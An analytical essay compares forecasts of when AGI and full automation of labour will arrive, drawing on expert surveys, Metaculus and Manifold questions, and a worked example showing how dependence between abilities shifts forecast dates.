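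Every round of the survey has produced a later date for full automation than for machines that beat people at every task. If anything, full automation should come first, because occupations consist largely of tasks, and machines that beat people at every task could presumably do every occupation too. The table gives the year by which the combined answers reached a 50% chance. The 2016 date for full automation comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which put it 122 years away, and the 2024 dates come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

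| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The latest round surveyed 1,580 researchers in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026. The sample probably under-represents people at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences it is drawn from.

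Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap but suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or may have forecast adoption despite the instructions. Their answers about full automation could also have been influenced by the questions before it, which asked when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated, and then asked for a job they expected to be among the last that machines could do.

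That last possibility is the most relevant to generality. The phrase "every task" lets respondents imagine one very capable machine, while asking them to name the last job makes them think about the hardest case. Researchers could test this by asking about HLMI after the same warm-up questions. Respondents may also be poor judges of which case is hardest, since the category they named most often was computing and mathematical work, where AI has since advanced fastest.

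The survey's HLMI question required machines to beat people at every task, which makes the later date for all occupations puzzling. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, instead describes HLMI as the ability to do *most* professions as well as a typical person. Under that definition, a later date for *all* occupations would be natural.

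The 69 years don't measure how much generality delays AI, because other changes of wording also move the dates a lot. Grace and colleagues found that the 50% point for HLMI was 34 years away when they asked for the chance of it by a given year, but only 17 years away when they asked for the year in which a given chance would be reached.

### One panel, two dates

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, allows a cleaner comparison because the same panel forecast both a single ability and a very general system. In April and May, the panel estimated when AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours. The median estimate was 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests).

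The panel also forecast when AGI would arrive. To count as AGI, a system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The experts' median was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which both groups gave an 80% chance. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't would push the experts' median to the late 2050s.

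The experts placed the general system about 20 years after the software ability. Much of that gap probably comes from the word "every". Some of it comes from a higher standard of performance, and some may be delay in recognising AGI, since the question asks when most of the panel will agree that it exists.

### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has run separate questions on "weakly general" and "general" AI since 2020. An earlier version of the weaker question, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires a single unified software system that can do four things:

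1. Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots.
2. Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can tell what an ambiguous word refers to.
3. Match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admission exam, using images of the pages and having had fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
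4. Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play.

A typical college-educated person can do all of these easily. The "general" question requires a wider range of abilities and a higher level of performance, including things that only some people can do. Manifold, a prediction market, has a copy of the question titled *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Its first criterion is a two-hour Turing test in which hostile judges can send text, images and audio. According to Longterm Wiki, the other criteria are robotic abilities and high scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects, and APPS, a set of programming problems.

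"Unified" is meant to exclude a collection of specialised programs, one for each criterion. The system has to be integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an exam question, for example, or report its progress in the game. This requirement is a weak safeguard, because a language model could watch a separate game-playing program and report that program's progress.

The weaker question resolves when someone demonstrates such a system, or when the system's developers make a "confident credible statement" that it meets the criteria. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts of his choosing vote. A company could therefore resolve the question early by making an announcement, without a public test. The question could also stay open long after capable systems exist, because developers have little reason to demonstrate a system playing an old Atari game, and a model trained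 on much of the web has very probably seen more than ten SAT exams. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one bettor bet "no" because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the rule about unified systems.

A system could instead meet the stronger question's criteria without being general. Traders in a small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, put a 76% chance on the system that settles the question not being general enough for the market's creator to call it AGI. The creator worried about a rigid model that meets the criteria but can't develop new abilities for itself.

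The table shows how the median forecasts have changed. The forecasts come from saved copies of two Metaculus questions, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), as well as Longterm Wiki's copy from March 2026 and Metaculus's lists of questions.

| When forecasters gave the date | Weakly general AI | General AI |
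|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | October 2026 | – |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | – |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

From December 2024 to June 2026, forecasters kept predicting that weakly general AI was about two years away, although models were improving quickly. They may have been predicting when someone would meet the question's detailed criteria more than when AI would have the abilities. The forecast dates for both weakly general and general AI then moved much closer to the present, and they are now a little over three years apart. The uncertainty is larger than that gap, since the middle half of the forecasts for general AI runs from March 2028 to October 2036.

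### Ten abilities at 90% each

Suppose a definition of AGI requires ten abilities, and each has a 90% chance of arriving by a certain year. If they are independent, the chance of having all ten is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

If all ten abilities depend on the same advance and arrive together, the chance of getting all ten is 90%. In an intermediate case, there might be a 5% chance that a shared obstacle, such as a chip shortage, blocks all ten, and otherwise each arrives independently with a chance of 94.7%. Each ability still has a 90% chance overall, but the chance of getting all ten is 55%.

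The same assumption changes the forecast date. Suppose the chance that a given ability is still missing halves every three years, so the ability has a 50% chance of arriving within three years and a 90% chance within ten. The table shows how long it takes to reach a 50% chance of having every required ability.

| Abilities required | If they are independent | If they arrive together |
|---|---|---|
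| 1 | 3 years | 3 years |
| 10 | 12 years | 3 years |
| 100 | 22 years | 3 years |

Two people can therefore agree on when AI will gain each ability and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Someone who thinks generality comes from one capacity will be closer to the right-hand column, and someone who thinks it is a collection of separate skills will be closer to the middle one. The common factor in language models' test scores can't settle the disagreement, because the abilities that all models still lack could arrive years apart.

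If the definition requires any nine of the ten abilities instead of all ten, the chance in the independent case rises from 35% to 74%. However closely the abilities are linked, an AI can't be more likely to have all ten than to have the hardest one. If robotics lags far behind the others, the forecast date for Metaculus's general AI therefore depends mostly on progress in robotics.

The forecasts by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, are close to the right-hand column. If nobody deliberately slows development, they all expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, which is roughly when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than work without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They expect little delay between the two because automated researchers would speed up work on whatever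 abilities are still missing. Their forecast relies heavily on METR's estimate of how much AI already accelerates progress at Anthropic, and they published it quickly, with a warning that the modelling might contain errors. They also assume that research is the main obstacle to the remaining abilities. That is plausible for mathematics, but less so for office work that a system must do for months before anyone can judge its performance.

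### Have forecasters expected too little?

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts about measurable AI abilities with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

Todd's own forecasts were far too low. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, more than most people did, but the best score had reached 94% by September. He expected 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the same date, and models reached 53% a year early. In the December 2024 survey, AI researchers' median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution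 to one such problem, Navier–Stokes.

One of Todd's explanations is that he misread how scores grow. Progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, so after a rise from 2% to 4% he should expect a later rise from 10% to 20%, not to 12%.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined forecasts for several benchmarks. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The median was well below the actual result on only one benchmark, a test of hacking. People who expected AGI soon and people who expected it much later were about equally accurate, so accuracy on benchmarks hardly helps to decide whose AGI date to trust.

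It is much less clear whether forecasters have also underestimated general competence. Nearly everything Todd scored was a benchmark or a revenue figure. Revenue is closer to a measure of general usefulness, and it also beat expectations: superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. But a few very popular uses, such as coding, could produce that much revenue. On the Metaculus question about weakly general AI, the December 2024 forecast now looks about a year too early, though this may be due to the question's detailed resolution criteria.

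Fast progress on benchmarks is still some evidence for an earlier AGI date. In the example with ten independent abilities, raising the chance of each from 90% to 95% raises the chance of all ten from 35% to 60%. But the date for the whole set should not become earlier by as much as the date for the ability that improved fastest.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a similar mistake in 2016 when he predicted that radiologists would be obsolete within about five years. In a June 2026 interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), he said that cheaper readings had led hospitals to do more scans, so they still needed radiologists. He also said he had based his idea of the job on a former student who only interpreted scans and never talked to people. Hinton was right that AI would learn to read scans, but radiologists do many other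 tasks.

### Should forecasters drop AGI?

Forecasters could avoid arguments over definitions by predicting abilities one at a time. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) does this for game play, logistics, video, game design and mathematics. In each field, it gives AI about an 80% chance of succeeding at an easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance at a harder one. The easier game-play task is to play Pokémon or something similar at least as well as a typical ten-year-old, without special training. Anyone can check such forecasts within months and learn from the errors, which isn't possible with a forecast of AGI in 2050.

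However, even one ability can be hard to define. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had been using METR's time horizon to predict when AI could replace a company's software engineers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they concluded that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to that point, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to measure how much AI speeds up the engineers.

A list of separate forecasts also leaves out how the abilities are linked. Researchers could easily fix this by asking the same people for the probability of each ability and of all of them together. The difference would show how far each forecaster treats generality as a single ability.

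The other alternative is to forecast AI's effects. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote from a machine learning conference, argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. On that view, knowing the date of AGI is of little use to someone planning a career or a policy. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* forecasts capability and effects separately. It gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and a 50% chance that AI will actually be doing half of them less than ten years after it gains that ability.

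Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”*, an excerpt from a book on the AI industry, argues that the size of AI's effects depends on generality, because automating 99.9% of a process can be vastly different from automating all of it. Suppose a job has ten steps that each take a worker an hour. If AI does nine of them instantly, the worker finishes ten jobs in the time one used to take, but output still depends on the number of workers. If AI also does the tenth, output depends only on how many copies of the system a company can run.

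Forecasts of economic growth partly support this. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarises a study in which Ezra Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public about growth if AI progress is slow, moderate or rapid. Respondents expected almost no extra growth from slow progress, 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year from moderate progress, and substantial gains only from rapid progress, the scenario closest to AGI. Even then, only the AI industry specialists expected growth above 4% a year, so most respondents evidently thought something besides AI's ability would limit growth.

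So far, forecasts of large economic effects have been less accurate than forecasts of AI's abilities. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, accepts that people who predicted rapid improvement were right, but asks where the growth and job losses are. Todd points out that most forecasters didn't expect large effects on employment or GDP by now. The absence of these effects could mean that AI still can't do whole jobs, or that companies are slow to use what it can do. OpenAI has strong reasons to use its own agents and few obstacles to doing so, but they still fail at more than half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours, so slow adoption can't be the whole explanation.
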